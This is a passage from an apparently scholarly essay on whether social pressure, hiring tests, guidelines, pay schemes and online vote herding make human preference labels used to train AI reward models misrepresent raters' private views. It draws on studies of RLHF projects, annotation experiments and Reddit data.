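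A developer who trains one model for both uses needs to know which role each label refers to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that reward models based on judgments in one context are unlikely to work well in others, and suggest learning separate values and weighting them according to context. Raters could say how funny a joke is and, separately, whether it would suit a council's website. If the form only asks which response is "better", each rater must decide what that means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who interpret a question differently may appear to have different values, in which case the developer should improve the question rather than personalise the system for each rater.

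### A standard, a fear or a guess

Even with a clear question, a rater could mark down the cruel joke for different reasons. She may believe, on reflection, that an assistant should not tell it, and would mark it down even if no one saw her answer. She may see nothing wrong with it but fear a penalty, such as a bad mark or less work. Or she may have no objection and no fear, but guess that most people would find the joke offensive and think her job is to reflect their opinion.

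The arguments for publicly defensible preferences support learning from ratings that reflect a standard the rater could defend in public. Ratings given out of fear are mainly evidence about whoever can punish the rater. Ratings based on a guess about what other people think are useful only if the guess is accurate, and pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge each other's private views, can make most people wrong in the same direction.

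A preference label does not record which of these produced it. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 raters, 10 click on the cruel joke and think it acceptable, while 30 prefer the mild joke and think an assistant should tell that one. The other 60 laugh at the cruel joke but click on the mild one, for the reasons in the table. Of these 60, those who act out of fear or on a guess see nothing wrong with the cruel joke.

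| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laughed, but hold a considered standard against the joke | 40 | 10 |
| Laughed, but fear a sanction | 15 | 35 |
| Laughed, but guess that others would object | 5 | 15 |
| Labels for the mild joke | 90 | 90 |
| Raters who think an assistant should avoid the cruel joke | 70 | 40 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mild joke leads by about 2.2 points in both groups. Yet 70% of the first group support the standard that the labels imply, and 60% of the second group reject it. Real raters are even harder to classify, because one person can have all three motives at once.

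Most of the men in the Riyadh study underestimated how many others shared their support for women working. If they had rated answers in front of one another, they might have resembled the second group. A system that learned from their public answers could have adopted a rule that nearly all of them privately rejected, and helped to preserve it through what Kuran calls collective conservatism.

Public standards also depend on who can punish dissent. In a country that jails critics of the government, a favorable opinion of the government is the easiest to defend in public. Raters answer to a company, so they could apply its worries about bad publicity as if they were moral standards when they label data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that many social norms are oppressive and lead people to want things that are bad for them.

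If the audience is prejudiced, social pressure may even lead people to favour the cruel joke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the people a harm would affect most, or in some disputes giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. A developer who did this would overrule the majority's public answers as well as its private ones.

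The opinions people suppress may also be true. Harsanyi's argument excludes malicious preferences, whereas the threat of a bad reputation discourages people from expressing any unpopular preference. Morris's honest adviser, for example, hid sound evidence to avoid looking prejudiced. The loss is especially serious when only a minority knows something, because nobody else can supply the information if its members keep quiet.

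### Writing the standard down

Someone can accept all these objections and still think private tastes are the wrong thing to learn. Developers could openly write down how an assistant should behave, instead of inferring a standard from raters who may be under pressure. In constitutional AI, for example, developers write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge responses. In a collective version, members of the public help choose the principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard both as steps towards making standards explicit. People can read a written rule against jokes that demean immigrants, criticise it and ask for an exception for fiction, which they cannot easily do with a reward model's scores.

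The drawback is that somebody has to choose the rules, and a person or model then has to decide which jokes are demeaning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject, and they expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where people have not agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules that people would hypothetically agree to. That would give a lot of power to whoever works out what those rules are.

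Actual negotiations can be unrepresentative too. Elster warned that if political participation takes much effort, most of those who persist will come from privileged groups, and some will take part because they want power. Participants who negotiate in front of one another may also support a rule because they are afraid to oppose it. The written standard would then contain the same kind of falsification as the labels, although outsiders could see and challenge the rule.

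Much of this dispute depends on facts about raters. If most of those who mark down the cruel joke would still do so when nobody could trace their labels, the labels probably reflect a standard, and more privacy would change little. If many would switch, a developer would need to ask them separately whether an assistant should tell the joke, since some might choose what amuses them and still think an assistant shouldn't tell it. The dispute also depends on how accurately raters guess other people's opinions, and whether the answers they are afraid to give are mostly malicious or merely unpopular. Elster's argument depends on whether people who must justify themselves in public are persuaded by the reasons they give or only learn what to say. Fear is a problem only if something in raters' instructions, screening or pay makes them believe one answer is safer than another.

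## Whether instructions, screening and pay push raters towards approved answers

Companies that buy preference labels test applicants, write guidelines and check the work because some raters would otherwise misunderstand the task or click at random. But these measures also show raters which answers the company likes. On a contested question, a company cannot easily tell whether a rater is careless or disagrees with it.

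Eckman and colleagues take from survey research a model of answering a question in four steps. Guidelines mostly affect the first step, where a rater works out what the question means. If the guidelines say that "better" means "more cautious", she is answering a different question. Pay and review affect the last step, where she decides whether to record the answer she has in mind. Hiring tests come before all four steps and determine who answers. A rater falsifies her preference only if she changes her answer at the last step.

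People may also change an answer at that step to save work. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who notice that "yes" brings follow-up questions and start saying "no" to finish sooner. Similarly, a rater who learns that choosing the frank answer about assisted dying leads to a request for an explanation might avoid that answer to save time, even if she does not care what anyone thinks of her.

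### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how the company chose about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so it tested applicants. Researchers marked any text in a set of prompts and responses that was toxic, sexual, political or otherwise likely to provoke strong negative feelings, then measured how often each applicant marked the same text. They also compared applicants' rankings of responses with their own and graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement on the marking and the rankings, but treated this as a rough guide.

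Raters can agree about which text is sensitive and still disagree about politics. For example, a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying could both mark a question about it as sensitive. Agreement on how to rank responses is closer to a test of whether raters share opinions, at least when the responses take different positions.

Other developers besides OpenAI have valued agreement. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions some who choose "super raters" from the labelers who perform best, for example those who agree most with the researchers. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, slides for a May 2026 course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter recommend that annotators pass a "gold set" before starting and that companies monitor agreement in real time. A gold set is a group of items for which the company has already settled the answers. It works well when the answers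 are facts, but on a contested question the "gold" answer is somebody's opinion.

A hiring test can make labels more uniform by favouring applicants who share the researchers' opinions and by teaching others to imitate them. In a hypothetical test, 100 applicants compare two answers about assisted dying, and the researchers prefer the balanced one, B. Sixty applicants prefer A, but 15 of them guess what the researchers want and choose B. The company hires the 55 applicants who chose B, including the 15 who prefer A. If these raters later answered in complete privacy, 15 of them (27%) would choose A, compared with the 60% of applicants who preferred it. The difference arises mostly because the company turned away the other 45 applicants who preferred A, and promising privacy to the remaining raters would not reveal it. Real tests are less severe because they use many items and tolerate some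 disagreement.

OpenAI partly checked the effect of its test by hiring a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. The untested labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3 about as much as the tested labelers did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73% for the tested group). So the test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team. But these figures cover every kind of task, and few tasks involved contested opinions, so even a strong effect on questions like assisted dying would hardly have changed the averages. Of the prompts OpenAI classified in the reward model's training data, about 8% asked for opinionated content and about 1% for a moral judgment.

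*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a different way of selecting workers. Anthropic's researchers looked at the most productive workers, about 20 people who supplied some 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. Anthropic did not remove workers for disagreeing with its researchers' choices, and agreement was poor, at about 63%.

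A worker on Anthropic's project therefore had less reason to fear losing her job over an unusual choice. The low agreement might mean that workers felt free to give their own opinions. It might also mean that they understood "helpful" differently from the researchers or missed factual errors, which the researchers had not expected them to check for thoroughly.

### What the written instructions ask for

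During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness while it collected training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. A labeler comparing a useful but risky answer with a careful refusal could therefore have chosen the useful answer in the first phase and the refusal in the second, even if her own opinion of them had not changed.

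For borderline cases, the evaluation guidelines told labelers to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This is a question about the labeler's own preference, but most people would expect a customer assistant to keep its opinions about assisted dying to itself. Labelers also recorded whether each response expressed an opinion or a moral judgment, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A labeler who has to record that answer A expresses an opinion might reasonably conclude that OpenAI would prefer answer B, though OpenAI may not have considered an opinion a fault.

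Labelers also learned what the researchers wanted by talking to them. OpenAI says it guided labelers through written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. The published guidelines therefore leave out some of what labelers learned about which answers the researchers preferred.

Anthropic gave its workers much lighter guidance. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest responses, but largely let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Confident workers could therefore follow their own judgment, but a nervous worker would have had to guess what Anthropic wanted and would probably have assumed it wanted caution.

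For part of the data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then pick the more harmful of two responses. A worker who fears looking lax will pick the one a critic would object to, and the model then learns to avoid it. Her worry about approval therefore pushes the model towards caution here too, even though she picks the response she wants to distance herself from.

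Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This may have removed some falsified labels, if workers who chose against their own opinion marked only a weak preference. It would also have removed honest labels from workers who only slightly preferred one response.

Much of what outsiders know about more recent guidelines comes from leaks. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reported that Surge AI, a large data-labeling company, had left its safety guidelines in a public online document. This version, last updated in July 2024, covered how contract workers should handle sensitive subjects, including medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech.

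Guidelines from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were more openly political. Business Insider reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees for a report in February 2025. According to BusinessGhana's reprint, *Inside Grok's war on woke*, xAI told its annotators, whom it calls "tutors", to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One sample prompt asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. CBS News reports that the onboarding documents also said Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

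So the approved answer is not always the cautious one. An xAI tutor comparing the two answers on assisted dying might worry that B gives one side too much credit, and choose A to be safe. A rater at another company might choose B for fear of seeming to take sides.

Guidelines can also change often. Apfelpatient, a German-language site about Apple, covered a dispute over leaked guidelines for contractors working on Apple's AI. Apple denied the allegation against it and said changes to the guidelines were common. Its subcontractor Transperfect said it may adjust them up to 70 times a year. A rater who isn't sure she has read the latest rule on a subject has a reason to choose the answer that would be acceptable under most versions of it.

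Some companies also ask raters to justify their choices. In *Example RLHF guidelines*, published by the data company Mercor, raters rank several responses, explain the ranking in detail and attend regular feedback sessions. Written explanations may discourage careless clicking, but they also make an unpopular choice more noticeable and more work to defend.

### Following a rule and hiding an opinion

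A rater who applies a rule she dislikes is not falsifying her preference. If the guidelines say responses should not take sides on medical ethics, she can prefer answer A, mark B as better, and openly tell the company she would have written a different rule.

If 90 of 100 raters choose B under this rule, the company learns only that most of them can apply the rule. It would be a mistake to call the labels "human preferences" and conclude that 90% of people want an assistant to avoid taking sides.

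The distinction is harder to apply when a rule is vague. An xAI tutor might mark down a response as "woke" because she agrees with the rule, or because she disagrees with it but is doing her job. She might also mark down a response the rule doesn't clearly cover because she suspects her managers would dislike it. She is then responding to approval pressure, or at least to a guess about what the company wants. Vague rules probably lead to more guessing than precise ones because they leave more decisions to the rater.

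Letting raters answer privately would not fully separate these motives. Some raters follow a rule they dislike only because somebody checks their work, and would go back to choosing the answer they prefer if the checks stopped. A researcher might conclude that these raters had stopped falsifying their preferences, when in fact they had been correctly answering the question the company asked.

### Pay that depends on agreement

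A payment scheme can make honest answers cost raters money even if nobody disapproves of their opinions. For example, suppose a user asks for comments on his short story. Response A is encouraging, and response B tells him that the plot does not work. A rater prefers B but expects 60% of the other raters to choose A. The company pays her a 10-cent bonus whenever her choice matches that of a randomly picked rater, so she can expect an average bonus of 6 cents for choosing A but only 4 cents for choosing B.

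expected bonus for choosing A = 0.6 × 10 = 6 cents

expected bonus for choosing B = 0.4 × 10 = 4 cents

Honesty therefore costs her 2 cents an item on average. If the bonus is b and she expects a share p of the others to choose A, the cost is

b(2p − 1)

If she expects 90% of them to choose A, honesty costs 8 cents. If she expects only 30% to choose it, she earns 4 cents more by being honest. The bonus thus rewards honesty from people who think they are in the majority and penalises it from people who think they are in the minority. (Other payment schemes try to reward truthful answers instead.)

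Two cents would hardly sway a rater with a firm opinion, but it might sway one who only slightly prefers B. Over 200 similar comparisons, it adds up to $4. In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, 25 cents was enough to change some people's responses.

The scheme can also make a mistaken belief come true, as in Kuran's model, where people's expectations of one another determine the public result. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the blunt response B, but all of them think that 60% of the others will choose A. If nobody values honesty at more than 2 cents, all 100 choose A and collect the full bonus. A rater who then switched to B would expect to lose 10 cents rather than 2. The company sees perfect agreement on A, although most of its raters privately prefer B.

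Review can have a similar effect without a bonus. If a rater thinks that someone checks one comparison in 50, and that a choice the reviewer dislikes would cost her $5 in future work, that choice has an expected cost of 10 cents, five times the cost of an honest answer in the first example.

Raters on crowdwork sites have reason to worry about losing money, because requesters, the people who post tasks, can refuse to pay for work they reject as unsatisfactory. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) cites research on these rejections and a 2019 experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, who asked workers to judge whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers gave more consistent labels when the instructions told them to answer as they thought most other workers would. A company that measures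 quality by agreement would consider this an improvement, although the workers were now reporting their guesses about other people's answers.

Paying by the hour removes the financial reason to match other raters on each item. Anthropic paid some of its workers this way through Upwork, although about 80% of its data came from Mechanical Turk, where workers usually earn money per task. An hourly rater may still choose the approved answer if she thinks disagreeing could keep her from getting the next project.

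### Experiments that changed the task

In several experiments, people gave different labels when the task changed in ways unrelated to social pressure. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 Americans on Prolific whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which all used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. Three people judged each tweet in each version.

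| Version of the task | Judgments of "offensive" (%) | Judgments of "hate speech" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

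In both columns, the highest and lowest figures are about 7 points apart. The one-screen version produced the lowest rates, possibly because people ticked one box and moved on without considering the other. Kern and colleagues also suspect that some people were tired by their second batch of tweets.

The layout also slightly affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the labels from each version, then tested it on labels from all five. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

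Everyone in this experiment faced the same scrutiny, so it is not evidence that social pressure changes labels. But it shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of screen layout for social pressure. Seven points is similar to many of the biases that Blair and colleagues found in surveys. If raters at a strict company and a relaxed one gave labels that differed by 7 points, the layout of their screens might explain the whole difference.

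Eckman and colleagues describe a related experiment that gave half of the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels hardly changed. This is weak evidence against widespread self-censorship, because labelers who wanted to withhold their opinions could easily have done so. Some may have avoided the option for fear of looking lazy.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's labels without changing what those people wanted. Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle earns and loses points on its way to a destination, then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points earned along it or by how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best possible ones. The two methods sometimes favour different routes,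 because a vehicle can earn points while heading the wrong way.

In one experiment with 124 people, the researchers showed some participants figures from one method beside each route and showed the rest no figures. They did not tell anyone to use the figures, but the people who saw them made choices that fitted that method better than the control group's did. In another experiment, with 10 people in each group, the researchers taught participants one of the methods and gave them practice with feedback, and their choices also moved towards that method.

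The effects did not always last or improve the results. When participants moved on to a different game, those who had learned to count points still did so, but training in the other, harder method no longer had a measurable effect, which the researchers think was because it had tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some methods and settings but not others. A reward model trained on labels from people who had learned to count points performed comparatively poorly, even though those labels fitted the method better.

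Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful, because an algorithm learns better when people's choices match its assumptions. The participants risked nobody's disapproval, and few people have strong feelings about routes in a game. But AI companies also use training, practice and feedback, so they could presumably shift labels on contested subjects in the same way, intentionally or not. The displayed figures are especially relevant because nobody asked participants to use them. Some participants may have found the figures helpful, while others may have assumed the researchers wanted them to be followed, which would be a demand effect.

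The same paper cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to have. Such a rater's label also differs from her personal preference, but she is not seeking approval. These studies complicate the comparison with Kuran's citizens, who ignore the outcome because one declaration cannot change it. Some raters evidently care what the system will learn, even if their own labels have little effect on it.

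### What raters' attitudes and working conditions reveal

In a study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, raters' own attitudes affected their labels, so pay and review did not make everyone give the approved answer. The study asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to judge tweets directed at women in public life, and compared their labels with those of three of the researchers, one of them an expert on discrimination and free speech law. Workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with the researchers' labels and how many tweets they called hateful.

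So any pressure these workers felt did not make them all answer alike. It may still have made their answers more similar, which can't be ruled out because every worker had a requester who could refuse to pay. The result also shows that a company that hired only people who agreed with experts could unintentionally select for political and social attitudes.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine workers about how they approached the labeling. They concluded that labels depend on the platform, the instructions and outside circumstances as well as the worker's own motives. This fits the idea that raters feel pressure, but nine interviews are too few to show how common that is. Social desirability bias may also lead workers to present themselves to an interviewer as more conscientious or independent than they are.

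A stressful job could bias labels even if raters do not care about approval. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain may change which responses raters reward, for example by leading them to favour immediate emotional validation. Suppose 50% of raters choose a response when calm and 70% when strained. If half of the labels come from strained raters, 60% of all labels will favour that response. Hiring more raters to work in the same conditions would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the 50% expected from calm raters.

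Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data of their own. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling rather than from comparing AI responses. Fear of a reviewer could produce the same pattern as strain, since raters who share a reviewer might shift in the same direction.

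Replacing human raters with an AI model would remove the fear of losing work, but perhaps not the bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examined how language models label text for hate speech, political stance, irony and other qualities. It describes some models as too lenient, while others overcorrect or default to neutral labels. It also cites evidence that models give biased answers to survey questions, especially after training on preferences. If these tendencies come partly from human raters, an AI rater could keep reproducing the effects of pressure on those raters even after replacing them.

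### The missing experiment on anonymous labels

In their 2026 slides, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter list social desirability as a known problem in surveys and ask whether labels have the same problems. No published experiment appears to have answered this by randomly varying whether raters think their preference labels can be traced to them.

The closest comparison may be a trial at the AI conference UAI 2022 that hid reviewers' identities from one another in some paper discussions. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) includes a survey of 159 reviewers and senior reviewers. On a scale from −2 (strongly prefer to show identities) to 2 (strongly prefer to hide them), the average answer was 0.35, a weak preference for anonymity. This preference does not prove that reviewers would judge papers differently if they were anonymous. Reviewers also debate with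 colleagues they may meet again, whereas a rater mostly has to satisfy an employer.

An experiment on raters could settle much of the dispute if it included both contested comparisons and comparisons with a correct answer. If raters who believed their labels were untraceable chose the frank answer on assisted dying much more often, and were just as accurate on the factual items, that would be strong evidence that social pressure had been changing their labels. If they were also less accurate, they might have stopped taking care. If they chose the frank answer at most a point or two more often in a large sample, that would support the view that raters already answer honestly. The sample would need to include people who had failed the hiring test, because raters hired for agreeing with the company have less disagreement to hide.

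## How social pressure shapes the online text and votes used for training

Many of the people who wrote the online text that language models first learn from had an audience, although they had no reviewer and no pay to lose. Some developers also train reward models on readers' votes on posts, using those votes in place of raters' judgments.

Suppose a nurse belongs to an online forum about health care and privately thinks the law should allow assisted dying. The forum's text could fail to show her opinion for any of four reasons:

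1. She reads the forum but never posts.
2. She posts about other things but keeps quiet about this, because most members seem to disagree with her.
3. She writes that she opposes changing the law, because her colleagues read the forum.
4. She writes what she thinks, but a moderator removes the comment or the site's ranking system buries it.

She falsifies her preference only if she writes that she opposes the change. If she supports that claim with evidence she doesn't believe, she also falsifies her knowledge, in Kuran's sense. In the other three cases, the forum's text would understate support for assisted dying even if every comment were sincere. A developer who counted the comments could not tell which of the four cases had occurred.

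### The spiral of silence

In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence" to explain why people hold opinions back. People fear isolation, so they watch for signs of what others think and speak less when they believe they are in the minority. Their opinion is then heard less often and seems rarer than it is, which makes others who hold it more reluctant to speak.

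Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members oppose assisted dying and 40 support it. If half of each group comments, a reader sees 30 opponents and 20 supporters, which matches the forum's actual split. Ten of the supporters notice that they are outnumbered and stop, so opponents now write 75% of the comments. When five more supporters stop, the figure rises to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything untrue. Noelle-Neumann allowed for exceptions, including a "hard core" who speak up however few people agree with them.

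The effect is usually small. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski's *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and expressing a political opinion. If half of people think others agree with them and half are willing to speak, this correlation means that 55% of those who expect agreement would speak, compared with 45% of the rest. On the forum with 60 opponents, those rates would raise the opponents' share of the comments from 60% to about 65%.

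The correlation was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. A correlation that strong would raise the opponents' share to about 75%. People seem to worry more about those they know than about strangers, which suggests the nurse would be less likely to speak up in a forum full of colleagues than in one where nobody knows her.

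Most of this research shows that people who feel outnumbered speak less. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, points out that few studies have tested whether the silence grows over time. He surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and found that changes in how they saw public opinion were associated with changes in how much they spoke, as spiral of silence theory predicts.

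Pew Research Center's 2014 report *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* is often cited as evidence that social media makes people less open. Pew asked 1,801 American adults whether they would discuss Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, a subject on which the country was divided. While 86% would discuss it in person, only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it on those platforms. Of the 14% who would not discuss it in person, only 0.3%, or about one person, would do so on social media.

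People were also more willing to post if they thought their Facebook contacts agreed with them. Pew describes them as 1.91 times more likely to post, but that figure is an odds ratio. If 42% of people who did not expect agreement were willing to post, an odds ratio of 1.91 would mean that about 58% of those who expected it were willing.

Pew did not ask people why they would stay silent, so the survey does not show that fear caused the drop from 86% to 42%. Some may prefer talking to typing. The subject was also unusual, because people who had just learned that the government was collecting records of their calls and emails had a particular reason not to write about it online.

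### Private opinions on political forums

Reddit is a better test because developers train AI on its posts and votes, and its members usually write under pseudonyms. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed members of political subreddits (Reddit's forums). For each topic, members gave their own opinion, guessed what most of the forum thought, and said how likely they were to post their opinion under their main account. The analysis covers 439 responses from 58 people.

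Members said they would probably post 28% of the opinions they thought were in the minority and about half of those they thought most members shared. (The paper gives both 47% and 53% for the second figure.) The difference of 19 to 25 points is a better estimate of the effect of feeling outnumbered than the 28% alone, because members would also have kept quiet about many opinions they thought were popular.

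Zhao and colleagues also compared the political leanings of members of r/politics, a large forum for American political news, with those of the articles posted there. About 59% of active members described themselves as liberal, but 74% of the links went to liberal-leaning sources. People holding back minority opinions could produce a gap of about this size. If liberals posted at the rate for majority opinions and everyone else at the rate for minority opinions, liberals would write 71% to 73% of the posts. But the gap could have other causes. The forum accepts links only from approved outlets, a few enthusiasts may post most of the articles, and conservatives may link to liberal newspapers.

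Moderators may also discourage people from posting minority opinions. They removed between 16% and 41.5% of submissions, depending on the forum, and members were less willing to post such opinions where moderators removed more. Zhao and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought moderation would protect people from attack. They suggest that members may fear having their own comments removed, or that some moderators favour one side. This was a survey, not an experiment, so the link may instead exist because members are less willing to speak up on forums that need more moderation.

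None of these studies measured falsification. Zhao and colleagues asked whether people would post an opinion, not what they would write, and acknowledge that they could not tell a bold statement from a hedged one. Braghieri's students did change their answers when other students might see them, so people plausibly misstate their views online too, but how often they do so is unknown.

### Votes that follow other votes

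Other users cannot see who cast a vote, which seems to avoid these problems, but voters can see how a comment is already doing. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether this affects voters on an unnamed social news site where users vote comments up or down.

The researchers randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. They tracked 101,281 comments over five months, according to UPI (2013). That total includes the comments they left alone; Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that they voted on thousands. Because comments were assigned to groups at random, each group should have been equally good on average.

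One upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, as MIT News reported, and raised final scores by 25% on average. A downvote attracted more downvotes but also corrective upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers found herding after upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Herding among anonymous voters isn't preference falsification, because they have no reputation to protect. In a 2013 study of comment voting, an upvote may have drawn attention to a comment or persuaded people that it was good. "Social Influence Bias" (Taylor, 2013, *Science*) reports that the upvote brought in more voters, but not noticeably different kinds, and that it also changed people's opinions of the comments. This resembles a constructed preference more than a hidden one. The size of the effect may not carry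 over to other sites. Duncan Watts, who also studies social influence, asked whether this site's users were unusually positive.

### How Reddit scores become preference labels

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford turned Reddit votes into a dataset for training reward models. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. Both comments in a pair answer the same post, and the label marks the one that users preferred. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

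Comparing scores alone would favour early comments, because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose a user asks how to remove the seeds from raspberries. One person answers at 9 a.m. and finishes on 20, and another answers at noon and finishes on 30. SHP records that users preferred the noon answer, because it did better despite having less time. If the 9 a.m. answer had finished on 30 and the noon answer on 20, the researchers would have left the pair out, since the extra three hours could explain the difference. (One line in the dataset's documentation states the rule the other way round, but the rest of the documentation fits the version given here.)

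This rule deals with the head start but not with herding. If the first person to read the noon answer happens to upvote it, later readers become more likely to do the same, and the pair still qualifies. Citing Muchnik and colleagues, the Stanford researchers warn that SHP's labels may differ from what users would choose if they voted independently without seeing the scores.

If first votes were random, herding would do limited damage to a large dataset, because those votes would go to frank and cautious comments alike. Herding does more harm if the people who vote first have unusual tastes. For example, a forum's most committed members may check new comments constantly and vote for those that fit the forum's usual opinion. Later voters would then amplify a small group's preferences.

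SHP also leaves out any comment with a score below 2. A comment that users voted down to −5 does not appear even as the losing half of a pair, so unpopular opinions may be missing altogether. The researchers also chose well-moderated forums, where moderators had already removed some comments.

Much of the data covers topics on which people feel little social pressure. About 42% of the pairs come from engineering, cooking and baking forums, and few people would hide their opinion on how to seed raspberries. The main exception is r/changemyview, which supplies about 11% of the pairs and where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Even there the pressure may be unusual, because some of the people Zhao and colleagues surveyed were more willing to post a minority opinion on r/changemyview than on forums where most members agreed with them.

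### Recent systems that learn from votes

Researchers still use this kind of data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains and tests models on SHP. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) evaluates reward models on several benchmarks, including one with labels from upvote counts. Stanford NLP has also released *SHP-2*, a larger successor to SHP with data from Reddit and the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

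*WorldPM* (2025) describes a large preference model trained on data from StackExchange, which the developers chose after also collecting preference data from Reddit and Quora. They then used the model in their own training pipeline. But votes are only one source of preference data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference labels often come from language models acting as judges. Companies disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to say how much forum votes affect the assistants most people use.

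Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefPalette* that Reddit votes come closer to people's actual preferences than annotators' labels, which suffer from social desirability bias. In their example, a user wants something relaxing to watch, and an annotator might mark a recommendation of *Planet Earth* as better because it sounds cultured, though she would rather watch *Love Island*. They did not test whether annotators do this, but the example fits Kuran's prediction that people are more honest when nobody can see their choice.

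The Reddit survey partly supports this argument. Members said they would probably upvote 65% of comments expressing an opinion they shared but thought was in the minority, compared with 83% when they thought most members agreed. They would also upvote about half of the minority opinions they were unwilling to post themselves, so votes reveal some opinions that comments leave out. The gap between 65% and 83% is weak evidence of social pressure. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and some people upvote comments they consider worth others' time. A more serious limit is that people can vote only on comments somebody has written, so if nobody dares to post an argument for assisted dying, its silent supporters can't upvote it.

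Votes also reflect things other than agreement or helpfulness. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They treat votes as signs of engagement rather than direct measures of preference, because votes also depend on how many people see an answer. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and memorable, and very slightly less explicit in their reasoning. A reward model trained on votes might therefore learn to favour a cruel joke about immigrants if enough people laughed at it, whereas paid raters would have taught it the opposite.

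### Franker opinions and more extreme ones

A pseudonym can make people more willing to say what they would hide from their friends. *Effects of the "Spiral of Silence" in Digital Media* describes a 2008 study by Ho and McLeod in which participants were more willing to give their opinion on same-sex marriage online than in person. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) cites research on an Italian election in which most of the controversial political opinions appeared on anonymous and pseudonymous forums.

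These findings seem to contradict Pew's because Pew asked about Facebook and Twitter, where many people post under their own names to an audience that knows them. Anonymity doesn't remove the effect entirely. Zhao and colleagues found it on Reddit, and cite an experiment by Yun and Park in which people held back minority opinions even on a completely anonymous forum. A pseudonym also builds up a reputation, and some members who were unwilling to post a minority opinion under their main account said they would use a temporary "throwaway" account.

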